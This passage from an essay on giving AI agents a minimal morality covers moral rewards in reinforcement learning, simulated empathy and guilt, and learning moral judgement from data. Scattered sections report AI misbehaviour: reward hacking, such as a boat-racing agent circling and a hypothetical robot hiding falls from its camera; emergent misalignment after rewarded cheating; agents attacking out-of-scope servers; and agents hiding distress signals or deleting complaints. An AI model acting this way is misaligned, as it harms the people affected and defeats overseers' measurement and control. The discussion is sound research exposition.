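If the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.8 and the classifiers favour that action with probability only 0.1, then a weight *α* of 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.45. At this weight the agent's points fell by nearly half, and at full weight it played no better than chance. On these totals the older conscience offers the better trade-off. However, the newer method does not require retraining the agent and can target one kind of conduct at a time. At full weight, killings fell to about half the level of random play. A user can also reverse a setting to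 make the method promote a violation, so the moral content again depends on whoever sets the reward or the weights.

### What self-interest teaches

An agent might not need a moral term if it lived among others who rewarded it for behaving decently and punished it when it didn't. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the members of a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Every agent aimed to survive and reproduce. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin agents also cared about their relatives, reciprocal agents cared about anyone who shared their moral concern, and universal agents cared about everyone. They could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight. Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps.

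At least one universal agent was alive at the end of 12 of the 20 runs, compared with 10 runs for reciprocal agents, 8 for kin agents and 4 for selfish agents. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help and would compete for food. When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived in all four runs. Zhou and colleagues explain that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative partner for a selfish one, whereas universal agents helped without having to judge anyone. They also say that having little time to talk favours universal agents, but in that setting reciprocal agents survived in three of the four runs and universal agents in two. With so few runs, a difference of one is weak evidence for either type.

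The prompts assigned each agent its type and children inherited it, so no agent in the simulation learned to be moral. The results concern which dispositions survive, and they may partly reflect text about cooperation in the language models' training data. Still, they suggest that self-interest can favour decent conduct when others remember how they have been treated and can refuse to help. It may not favour treating everyone decently. In the setting with plenty of food, kin agents survived most often, in six runs out of eight, partly because they benefited from the universal agents' help while keeping their own surplus for their families. A hospital robot does not need its patients to share food or hunt with it, so self-interest would give it little reason to slow down for them.

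### Many values in one number

A moral reward usually has to be a single number. In the Jiminy Cricket games, an agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of its bad actions. One murder scores 3 and two thefts score 4, so an agent that murders once gets a lower immorality score than one that steals twice. The degrees were only meant to rank kinds of conduct, but adding them treats the ranks as amounts.

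Sagar tried to keep more of the detail by scoring actions on five dimensions from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each dimension has a vice and a virtue, and a set of weights *w* represents a particular moral outlook:

penalty = *γ* × sum of *w* × (vice − virtue)

Suppose an agent betrays a companion to help a stranger. This counts as a vice under loyalty and a virtue under care. If both have a weight of 0.2 and *γ* is 10, the two cancel and the penalty is 0, the same as for a morally neutral action. If loyalty has a weight of 0.3 and care 0.1, the penalty is 2. Sagar took some of the weights from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, and reports that different weights led to different behaviour. The weights show the designer's priorities, but the agent still acts on a single combined number.

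Another option is to keep several rewards and rank them. The agent first looks for policies that do best on the most important value, then uses the next value to choose among those, and so on. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) discuss a design of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. They prefer it to a single number because it can represent an action as good in one respect and bad in another, but they object that the ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but it does not follow that a child's welfare outweighs a promise in every situation.

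### Having to do harm in order to learn

Learning by trial and error can hurt people, which is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent that betrays its opponent there only takes away points. Tennant and colleagues' model played 5,000 rounds against Tit-for-Tat in each training run. If the hospital robot needed 5,000 deliveries and picked among its three routes at random, it would take the busy corridor about 1,667 times and knock down about 333 patients. It would do less damage if it learned along the way, but it could learn about the falls from its reward only by causing some.

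The usual reply is to train the agent in simulation. An agent can kill characters in a text adventure without hurting anybody, and designers can deploy it in the real world once it has stopped killing them. But a simulated patient falls only if somebody has programmed falls, and the reward for avoiding them is only as good as that program. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that agents trained on many games that reward murder and theft will keep those habits afterwards. Researchers on safe exploration try to prevent harm while the agent is still learning. They have kept robots from damaging their own hardware, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this work has mostly used simple environments.

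The agent could also ask before it acts. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss Abel and colleagues' analysis of a toy problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent does not know whether ethics requires it to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can first ask a companion which it is. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. The agent therefore asks, and can learn that killing is wrong without killing anyone. Without a companion, the same calculation would lead it to kill. Even with one, it acts ethically only if the companion's answer is correct.

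### Gaming the reward, and what it does to a model's character

Sagar recalls an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The agent drove in circles, crashing into other boats and collecting bonus points indefinitely, instead of finishing the race. An agent could exploit a moral reward in the same way. A robot that loses points whenever its camera records a fall can keep its points by pointing the camera elsewhere. Tennant and colleagues avoided the problem because their utilitarian reward concerns the game's points themselves. Outside games, designers have to reward something they can measure and hope that it continues to match what they care about.

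When training rewards misbehaviour, intentionally or not, the model may also misbehave outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, which they called emergent misalignment. The same year, Taylor and colleagues found that learning to exploit harmless tasks could also lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. One of their tasks was to write a thank-you note, which was graded by counting phrases like "grateful". If this happened regularly, a small fault in a moral reward could worsen behaviour that the reward did not cover.

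Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training a model in good character first would protect it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking them.

One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60% in that time and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the team kept rewarding rule-following on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The harmful reward trained away a good habit, much as Tennant and colleagues had used a moral reward to train away a selfish one.

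Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. Giving the models reasons for the rules made little difference.

The other experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one test whose tasks can only be passed by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on tasks like the thank-you note, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. Extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero after both kinds of training, but rewarding harmful answers had milder effects. It made every model take harmful actions more often in simulated work as an agent. It also made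 the original model lie more, but hardly affected lying in the character-trained models.

Rewarding the wrong thing can thus cause emergent misalignment, but does not always do so. Khursheed and colleagues used one model of one size and trained it in a deliberately artificial setting, where every programming environment allowed cheating. They suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's character could be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew. In one of these, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

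### Goodness, rightness or reasons

Designers who call a reward "moral" don't always say which moral notion the number represents. Knoks and Slavkovik consider several candidates, drawing on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as good, right and reason, in morality and elsewhere.

A reward cannot represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an action is either right or wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik instead call policies right, and actions right as parts of policies. The hospital robot loses 5 points by taking the slow route, so the action is bad if judged by its own reward. It is still the right action under those rewards, because it belongs to the policy with the highest total.

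Rewards might instead represent reasons, which do have degrees, since one reason can be stronger than another. But an action usually has several reasons for and against it, and they differ in kind. A promise to a friend and an injury to a stranger are not obviously amounts of the same thing. The busy corridor's average of −22 combines two minutes of walking with a one-in-five chance of hurting somebody, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed. For the same reason, a robot that can only report that it maximised its reward has not justified what it did.

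The remaining candidate is goodness in some respect, as when a run is good for a person's health but bad for their comfort. Rewards fit this kind of goodness best, but an ordinary reward function covers only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore favour designs with several reward functions, which can cover more.

They also want the moral reward to be separate from the task reward, arguing that there is no principled basis for calling behaviour moral when the two are blended. By this standard, Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian and deontological agents qualify, but the agent with the mixed reward does not, even though it also learned not to betray cooperators. That seems too strict a test for minimal morality, since a player who isn't betrayed is no worse off because the agent's rewards were blended.

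The test is also too lenient in one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that if the ethical reward for killing three people in Cake or Death is 3, then killing them is morally right by that reward function. They call the moral theory behind the example very odd. But it seems odd only to someone who already thinks that killing people is worse than baking them a cake, and the agent has no basis for that judgement until it gets one from a reward function.

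## Learning harm from the reactions of those affected

In the designs described so far, people had to decide in advance which outcomes were bad. The people an agent hurts could supply some of that information when they cry out, pull away or complain, and so could bystanders who object on their behalf. An agent that learned from these reactions might discover harms its designers had never thought of. Small children seem to learn partly this way, and several machine designs borrow ideas from human empathy and guilt.

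### Moral and conventional wrongs in children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that until about the age of six, children equate wrong behaviour with behaviour that gets punished. Such a child resembles an agent trained with penalties. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel thought that even young children distinguish moral wrongs, which are wrong because of what they do to somebody, from breaches of convention, which are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

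The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a test that Turiel developed. A researcher tells a child about a familiar misdeed, such as pushing somebody off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or at another time, and then asks why it is wrong. Researchers take the child to be treating the act as a moral wrong if the child condemns it wherever it happens and whatever the authorities allow.

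In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, children overwhelmingly answered as Turiel had predicted. They thought that hitting and stealing would be wrong even with permission, usually because of the harm, but that chewing gum in class would be fine if the teacher agreed. Most children made the distinction by age four. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds condemn hitting even where teachers or parents allow it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts". *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds also acted on the distinction, protesting when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but not a conventional one.

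Turiel thought that children learn that harming others is wrong from harmful events themselves. A child who sees another child pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt. She then compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, prefers that there had been no push, and concludes that people should not push each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves a lot unexplained, including why she prefers that somebody else is unhurt. The studies also don't show that children learn this only from victims. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that children receive strong signals of encouragement and disapproval in their early interactions, well before they can take Turiel's test.

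In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair offered a possible explanation for the preference. He proposed that people have a violence inhibition mechanism, which makes an aggressor draw back at a sad face or the sound of crying, much as some animals stop fighting when an opponent submits. A child who has this reaction often enough while hurting others would come to have it at the mere thought of hurting them. On this view, the distress signal already has a negative value, and the child learns from experience which actions produce it.

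### Experiments that dispute the distinction

Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked similar questions of orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and of Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also thought it a serious moral wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, which the Americans did not think wrong at all. Turiel replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, because the Indian participants believed the meal would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation.

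To avoid this problem, Jonathan Haidt asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. His stories included a family that ate its own dog after a car killed it. Poorer participants in the United States and Brazil were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral wrongs. However, one of his two test questions was whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and Turiel's school rejects that question because people punish breaches of convention too. Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's, and still found that people treated many acts as moral wrongs while calling them harmless.

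Shaun Nichols argued that strong emotion, rather than harm, sets these wrongs apart. Participants in his experiment thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed spitting. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment, 71% of their participants said the spitting affected the other guests badly, and those participants were more likely to say it was wrong even with the hosts' permission. Royzman and colleagues suggest that people have an evolved prohibition against harming others, which they compare to Asimov's first law of robotics.

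Most of these disputes are about whether acts other than harm can be morally wrong. They matter much less for a minimal morality that covers only harm than for a definition of morality. A finding by Fessler, Barrett and colleagues is more of a problem for a minimal morality, because it concerns harm itself. They found that people judged harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away. A machine that learned from people's reactions could therefore learn to care less about distant victims.

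### Learning norms from other people

Malle's article on Robohub describes two ways in which children learn norms. In the first, they notice what people usually do, then observe how others respond when somebody departs from it. The severity of the response shows whether the norm is a strict rule or a habit of convenience. Children cannot learn this way about situations they have never met or things that nobody does. In the second, other people fill those gaps by showing or telling children what to do. Malle thinks children accept this teaching partly because they want approval and fear exclusion.

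Malle proposes that robots could learn in both ways. Nobody is likely to expose a robot to years of family life, so it could watch films and television instead, with people helping it to categorise what it sees. People could also teach it through speech and demonstration, provided it understands that most rules apply only in certain contexts. He thinks judging the strength of a response is harder than detecting regularities.

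Even a robot that judged reactions perfectly would learn which norms are strict rather than which acts do harm, because a breach of etiquette can also provoke a severe response. To separate the two, as the children in Turiel's studies do, the robot would need to look at the victim as well as the angry bystanders. Film would be a risky source for this because audiences and characters often cheer when the hero hurts somebody.

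A machine may also not learn from these signals what a child learns. In an online conversation, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, discussed a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most children learn at least some of the first lesson, and Yudkowsky thinks they do so only because evolution has given them the traits needed to learn it. He compares this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but only in a species with the right biology. One of the traits he has in mind is a tendency to feel what one imagines someone else feeling, which makes people wince when someone else drops a rock on his own foot.

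Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, that a five-year-old may try both rules but is bad at hiding things and gets caught even when he expects not to. He settles on never stealing and doesn't test the rule again later. Yudkowsky answered that experimental psychology has shown people are far from blank slates and that, for example, they reason better about cheats than about logically identical puzzles. That makes inborn parts likely, but it doesn't show which ones a child needs to stop stealing. Alexander also asked why engineers couldn't copy the human design. Yudkowsky replied that current training methods wouldn't produce anything like an evolved human, whatever goal designers chose. The experiments below are attempts to build in just one part.

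### Changing places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman built an agent that asks how it would fare in another's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took the idea from the golden rule. The agent first learns the usual values *Q*(*s*, *a*), its own expected total reward for each action. After each step, the program builds an imaginary state in which the agent and the other party have swapped places, and uses the agent's own values to estimate how good that state would be. A second set of values, which guides the agent's choices, learns to match this target:

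target = *β* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)] + (1 − *β*) *γ* max *Q*(*s′*(swapped), *a′*)

Here *r* is the agent's reward, *s′* is the next state, and "max" picks the best next action *a′*. The discount factor *γ*, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is unrelated to the penalty with the same symbol in the text adventures. The selfishness weight *β* ranges from 1, for an agent that considers only itself, to 0, for one that considers only the other.

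In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. If they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The game ended if the robot was harmed, and the cat disappeared if it was harmed. When the robot is above the cat, swapping their positions puts the robot below, where it has learned that it is in danger.

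Suppose the robot expects 100 more points if it moves above the cat and 90 if it moves away, because removing the cat would remove the only danger in the room. In the cat's place, it would expect 20 points if the robot moved above the cat and 90 if the robot moved away. Ignoring discounting, a fully selfish robot compares 100 with 90 and moves above the cat. With *β* at 0.5, the robot averages its own expected points with those it would expect in the cat's place, so it compares 60 with 90 and moves away.

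In the experiments, less selfish robots harmed fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived less well because they remained exposed to the danger. A standard agent that lost 100 points for each harmed cat also learned to do less harm. However, its designer had to think of the cat's injury in advance, whereas the empathic robot could generalise from its own injuries.

In a second test, a robot and a person who moved at random shared nine batteries. The first battery that each collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 points and leave none for the person, while a split of five and four would give the two a combined 7.4. The division was fairest at *β* = 0.5. At *β* = 0.25, the robot took less than the person did.

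The design models empathy, but the robot never observes the cat's reactions. It needs only the cat's position, which the program supplied even when the cat was out of sight. Bussmann and colleagues also wrote the place-swapping procedure by hand, and acknowledge that in a realistic setting the agent would have to learn it.

### Sharing another's hunger

An agent can also have a need of its own that gets worse when somebody else is in need. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their energy near a healthy level. Each agent has a drive, *D*, that grows as its energy moves away from that level, and the agent earns a reward whenever *D* falls.

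Their simplest environment imitates an experiment in which one of two monkeys, separated by a mesh, has all the food. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. Energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent eats. Yoshida and Man compared agents that cared only about their own energy, agents that could also observe the partner's energy, and agents whose drive included the partner's:

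*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

High energy gives a drive of about 0.05 and low energy about 3. If the agent is well fed and its partner is hungry, the combined drive is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55. Passing the food lowers it to about 0.08. Passing also carries a one-in-ten chance that the agent becomes hungry, which adds about 0.3 on average, so it is still clearly worthwhile. Without the second term, passing would give the agent only this risk and no benefit.

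Agents that only observed their partner's hunger rarely shared food, but agents with the coupled drive did share it, and both partners survived much longer. Coupled agents that could see their partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner was hungry, while those that could not see it passed food too often. In a larger environment where both agents could move, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner that was too weak to walk.

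The agents that only observed a need did not help, which is unsurprising because the formula gave them no reason to. Still, the comparison cleanly separates knowing about a need from valuing its relief. The researchers supplied that value themselves by setting the weight at 0.5.

In the last experiment, the agent could no longer look up its partner's energy. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own display, then applied what it had learned to its partner. In a grid environment, the pair lasted about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, about 2,150 when its drive was coupled to the inferred need, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it had both. This experiment comes closest to learning from a victim's distress, although the agent learned only to read the signal, which already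 mattered to it because of the coupling.

### Simulated guilt in language models

Guilt is an agent's own reaction to what it has done. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of a language model in a simulated 13-turn survival game. Each agent used 1 unit of power per turn. It could draw on a shared battery, give power to others, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid, which the prompt described as supplying hospitals and homes. When power was scarcest, each agent started with 10 units and needed another 2.5, and the battery held exactly enough for all four.

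Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, all available by 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31.3 times per game when power was scarce and 19.7 times when each agent started with far more power than it needed.

The researchers then gave two of the worst-behaved models a guilt level *C*, which they named after the stress hormone cortisol:

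*C*(next turn) = max(0, *C* − 1) + 10 if the agent used the grid

The level could not exceed 10. While it was high, the agent's prompt described it as feeling strong guilt and an impulse to correct its mistake. A second variable stood for satisfaction and rose when agents shared power or met at a discussion table. In some games the agent also kept written memories of its guilt. For comparison, other agents received moral and emotional instructions in their prompts from the start. The table gives the average number of times per game that the four agents used the grid.

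| Model and starting power | Instructions only | Guilt and satisfaction | With memory as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Every result in the table is a large improvement on the original behaviour, but without memory the guilt system clearly beat plain instructions only for Qwen under scarcity. When power was plentiful, instructions worked better for both models. Mohammadi and Yavari report that agents with simulated guilt apologised and gave power away without being told to, although the message about putting a mistake right is close to an instruction.

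With memory, under scarcity, Qwen's agents used the grid an average of 3.9 times per game, with little variation between games. Since there were four agents, this suggests that each used the grid about once and then stopped. One use gave an agent more power than it needed for the rest of the game, so it lost nothing by stopping.

The simulation had no patient, so the agents did not learn from anyone's reaction that the grid was harmful. Instead, the program raised the guilt level whenever an agent took the one action the researchers had marked as wrong, and they list this as a limitation.

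### When reactions mislead

A sedated patient does not cry out when a robot drops her. An agent that relied on her expression, as Yoshida and Man's agent relies on its partner's display, would detect nothing wrong. The empathic robot would do better here because it relies on its own experience of falling. But it can recognise only harms that it has suffered itself, so it cannot learn about an overdose, and neither design can detect harms that nobody notices.

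People also show distress when nobody has wronged them. A child may cry at a vaccination, and a robot that learned only from crying would learn to stop the nurse. Malle's article mentions a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when no doctor is available to approve it. Giving her the drug would end the distress signal but might kill her. Royzman and colleagues distinguish harms that depend on people's customs, such as the upset caused by someone wearing pyjamas to work, from harms that would remain if everyone approved of the act. To apply this distinction, a machine would have to work out what would happen under different customs, which takes more than a record of who was upset.

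An agent can also misjudge harm to someone who differs from it. A collision that only dents a robot may break a patient's hip, so a robot that judges her injury by its own damage would take too little care. It might also wrongly assume that she wants to be plugged in to recharge, as it does. Bussmann and colleagues suggest generalising physical harm widely but task rewards only narrowly, and letting others signal when the agent's empathy has failed. Yoshida and Man gave their agents identical expressions so that they could read each other, but a robot and a patient do not share the same expressions.

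Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, propose giving a machine approximations of hunger and pain, so that the same internal symbol could stand for its own experience and for another's. This proposal has not been tested in an experiment. *EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that learns to translate another agent's situation into its own terms. For example, it learned that the other agent's food pellets mattered to that agent as its own pellets mattered to itself. But in one environment it sometimes treated a button as food, because the other agent approached the door behind the button much as it approached food.

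An agent may also learn to suppress the signal. In Yoshida and Man's last experiment, the coupled drive depended on what the agent inferred from its partner's display. If the agent had been able to alter the display, hiding the hunger would have earned the same reward as feeding the partner. Killing the partner could have earned slightly more reward. If the partner's term disappeared at death, the drive in the earlier example would fall from 1.55 to 0.05, compared with 0.08 after a meal. The agents could do neither, since they could not change the display and the game ended when either of them died.

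The guilt formula has a similar weakness, because it contains no term for repairing the damage. An agent's guilt falls by 1 each turn whether or not it makes amends, so an agent trained to avoid guilt could learn to wait for it to fade. Mohammadi and Yavari chose the settings so that the effect of guilt would last about three turns.

In Alexander's explanation of why children stop stealing, a five-year-old gives up on the strategy "don't get caught" because he is too clumsy to make it work. This gives little reassurance about an agent that can sedate a witness or delete a complaint, because the strategy might work very well for it.

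## Learning moral judgement from examples and text

People have already judged many actions and written about many more. An agent that learns from these records can learn that falls are bad without knocking anybody down. It also cannot stop people from giving these judgements, because they gave them before it acted. But the agent depends on how well the judgements cover the situations it will meet.

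### A minimalist moral agent

Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, proposed an agent of this kind that needs few ethical assumptions. Its main input is moral data, which describe how people typically behave. It also has background knowledge about the situation and a set of dispositional traits, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as a generous person's tendency to give when somebody is in need. The agent learns from all this to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it is supposed to predict a behaviour consistent with the cases it learned from.

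Muntean and Howard suggest neuroevolution as the learning method. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many adjustable connections. Neuroevolution applies simulated evolution, which Della Foresta considered for game-playing programs, to a population of such networks. Each new generation consists of randomly changed versions of the networks that best matched human conduct in the training cases.

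For the hospital robot, the inputs might include the width of a corridor and whether a patient is using a walking frame. Someone would have to include walking frames as an input, but would not have to write a rule about them. The data are a bigger worry, because a design with few ethical assumptions takes most of its moral content from its examples, and typical behaviour is not always right. If hospital porters routinely leave trolleys across fire doors, the agent will learn that this is acceptable.

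### How many judged cases are enough

In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues treat moral learning as finding a function that gives the right action for each context. In an epidemic, for example, the context might be how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the actions might include isolating patients or giving them an unsafe vaccine. They use a standard result from learning theory to estimate how many examples the learner needs.

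Suppose the learner has *N* candidate rules, and at least one of them gives the right answer in every case. The learner sees *m* randomly chosen cases with the right answers attached, and keeps a rule that gets them all right. The danger is that a bad rule may get them all right by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction *ε* of all cases. Its chance of getting one random case right is then less than 1 − *ε*, and its chance of getting all *m* right is less than (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*). Since there are at most *N* bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most *N* × e^(−*εm*). To keep this chance below *δ*, the learner needs

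*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

Twenty yes-or-no settings give 2^20 possible rules, about a million. If the learner may be wrong in 1% of cases and the procedure may fail 5% of the time, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,690 cases. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 cases, but halving the permitted error doubles the total.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the size of a neural network. If a network has a million parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each can take 256 values, the formula requires about 555 million judged cases. Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody can guarantee this without knowing more about the candidate rules.

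Moral cases break several of the assumptions behind the formula. If two people judge the same case differently, no rule can agree with both of them. A learner can then aim only to do almost as well as the best available rule. The textbook guarantee for coming within one percentage point of that rule requires 2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *ε*² cases, or about 351,000 in the same example. Even the best rule would only be the one that matched the most judgements. Shaw and colleagues add that an action can be proved moral only relative to some ethical theory.

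Large language models also represent disagreement poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared their judgements of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models' judgements matched people's when most people agreed, but didn't reflect the range of opinion on more divisive dilemmas. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did, although prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap.

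The formula also assumes that the training cases come from the same mixture of situations that the agent will meet, and it counts all mistakes equally. The hospital robot's route B leads to a fire with a blocked door once in 10,000 trips. A random sample of 1,690 trips along it has about a 16% chance of including a fire. A rule that misjudges every fire but no other trip is wrong on 0.01% of trips, so it meets the 1% standard.

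Finally, the learner needs a restricted set of candidate rules that contains a good one. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method does better than any other on average if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one. Shaw and colleagues admit that finding a suitable set of rules and enough examples may be harder than specifying the moral decisions top-down.

Shaw and colleagues propose a different test, in which a machine has to behave only as well as people do. Many learning agents would share their decisions and adjust towards one another, giving more weight to agents whose actions they consider moral. If the agents communicate often enough, they are certain to converge on a common position. But each agent judges the others by its own current principles, so a group trained on bad examples could converge on a bad morality. Shaw and colleagues expect the human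 training data to keep the agents within the range of human morality, but some human moralities have accepted slavery.

### Delphi

In 2021, researchers in Seattle released Delphi, an online system that answered moral questions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They took the approach from an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to find the patterns in the moral opinions of many different people. Delphi therefore predicts what people would say about an action, rather than working out what is right from a theory.

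Delphi could respond to small changes in a situation. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. On new examples, it gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period.

The sample-size formula could not have predicted this success. Delphi had about 11 billion parameters, so with 256 possible values for each, the formula would have given a requirement of about 6 trillion judged cases. Delphi may have succeeded with fewer partly because Jiang and colleagues built it on a model that had already learned from large amounts of text and from questions about common sense.

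The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. If these had resembled the test examples, its 7.2% error rate would have meant about 288,000 wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases. They tested it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, worked on reducing its social biases, and put an improved version online. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites a study by Fraser and colleagues, who found that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, such as putting personal autonomy above community and divinity. Delphi's 92.8% test accuracy could not have revealed this slant, because the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples and would have shared it.

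### How text carries knowledge of consequences

Current language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The training program compares the model's prediction with what the author wrote, then adjusts the model to make the author's text more likely. This can teach a model about consequences because authors describe them. For example, a model will predict a story about a blocked fire door better if it represents the fact that people inside may be unable to get out.

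The consequence engines described earlier lacked this sort of knowledge unless somebody programmed it in. A language model can learn from text what fire doors are for, without observing a fire. But text is a poor source of local details. It probably contains nothing about how often patients fall in a particular corridor, so the hospital robot would still need observations to estimate that 20% risk.

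Writers also record what they think of the events they describe. Language models represent words and phrases as lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research by Schramowski and colleagues, who found a direction in this space that matched people's ratings of how socially acceptable phrases were. A model can therefore represent social approval, at least roughly, without separate training on a moral textbook like Delphi's.

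Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go further and argue that language models already have moral concepts. On their account, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it. A child learns the concept by connecting the word with effort, reward, rules and complaints. Pock and colleagues think a language model forms similar connections during training, although it learns only from text. They conclude that even models not trained to behave well are "already aligned to human values (in concept)".

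Pock and colleagues describe society's moral concepts as full of contradictions, which a model also learns. If a model called it harmless to help a friend spread fake news, they would consider treating the answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists somewhere in society, rather than correcting it at once. That may be useful to a sociologist, but a robot with every moral outlook in its training data still needs something to determine which one it acts on.

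### Moral competence or imitation

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to a test shows performance without competence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises their main worry, the "facsimile problem": nothing about how language models are built guarantees that a moral answer comes from anything like the reasoning it seems to express.

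The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, explained its proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of his university. Models have already encountered most existing moral tests and commentaries on the answers, so researchers need unfamiliar cases designed to catch a model that guesses the expected answer. They also need to change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so adding the party should affect the answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Models often fail such checks, and in one study they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

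The paper also discusses differences between cultures. It suggests that a clever test is unlikely to resolve them and that the world may need tests designed for particular cultures. May himself thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

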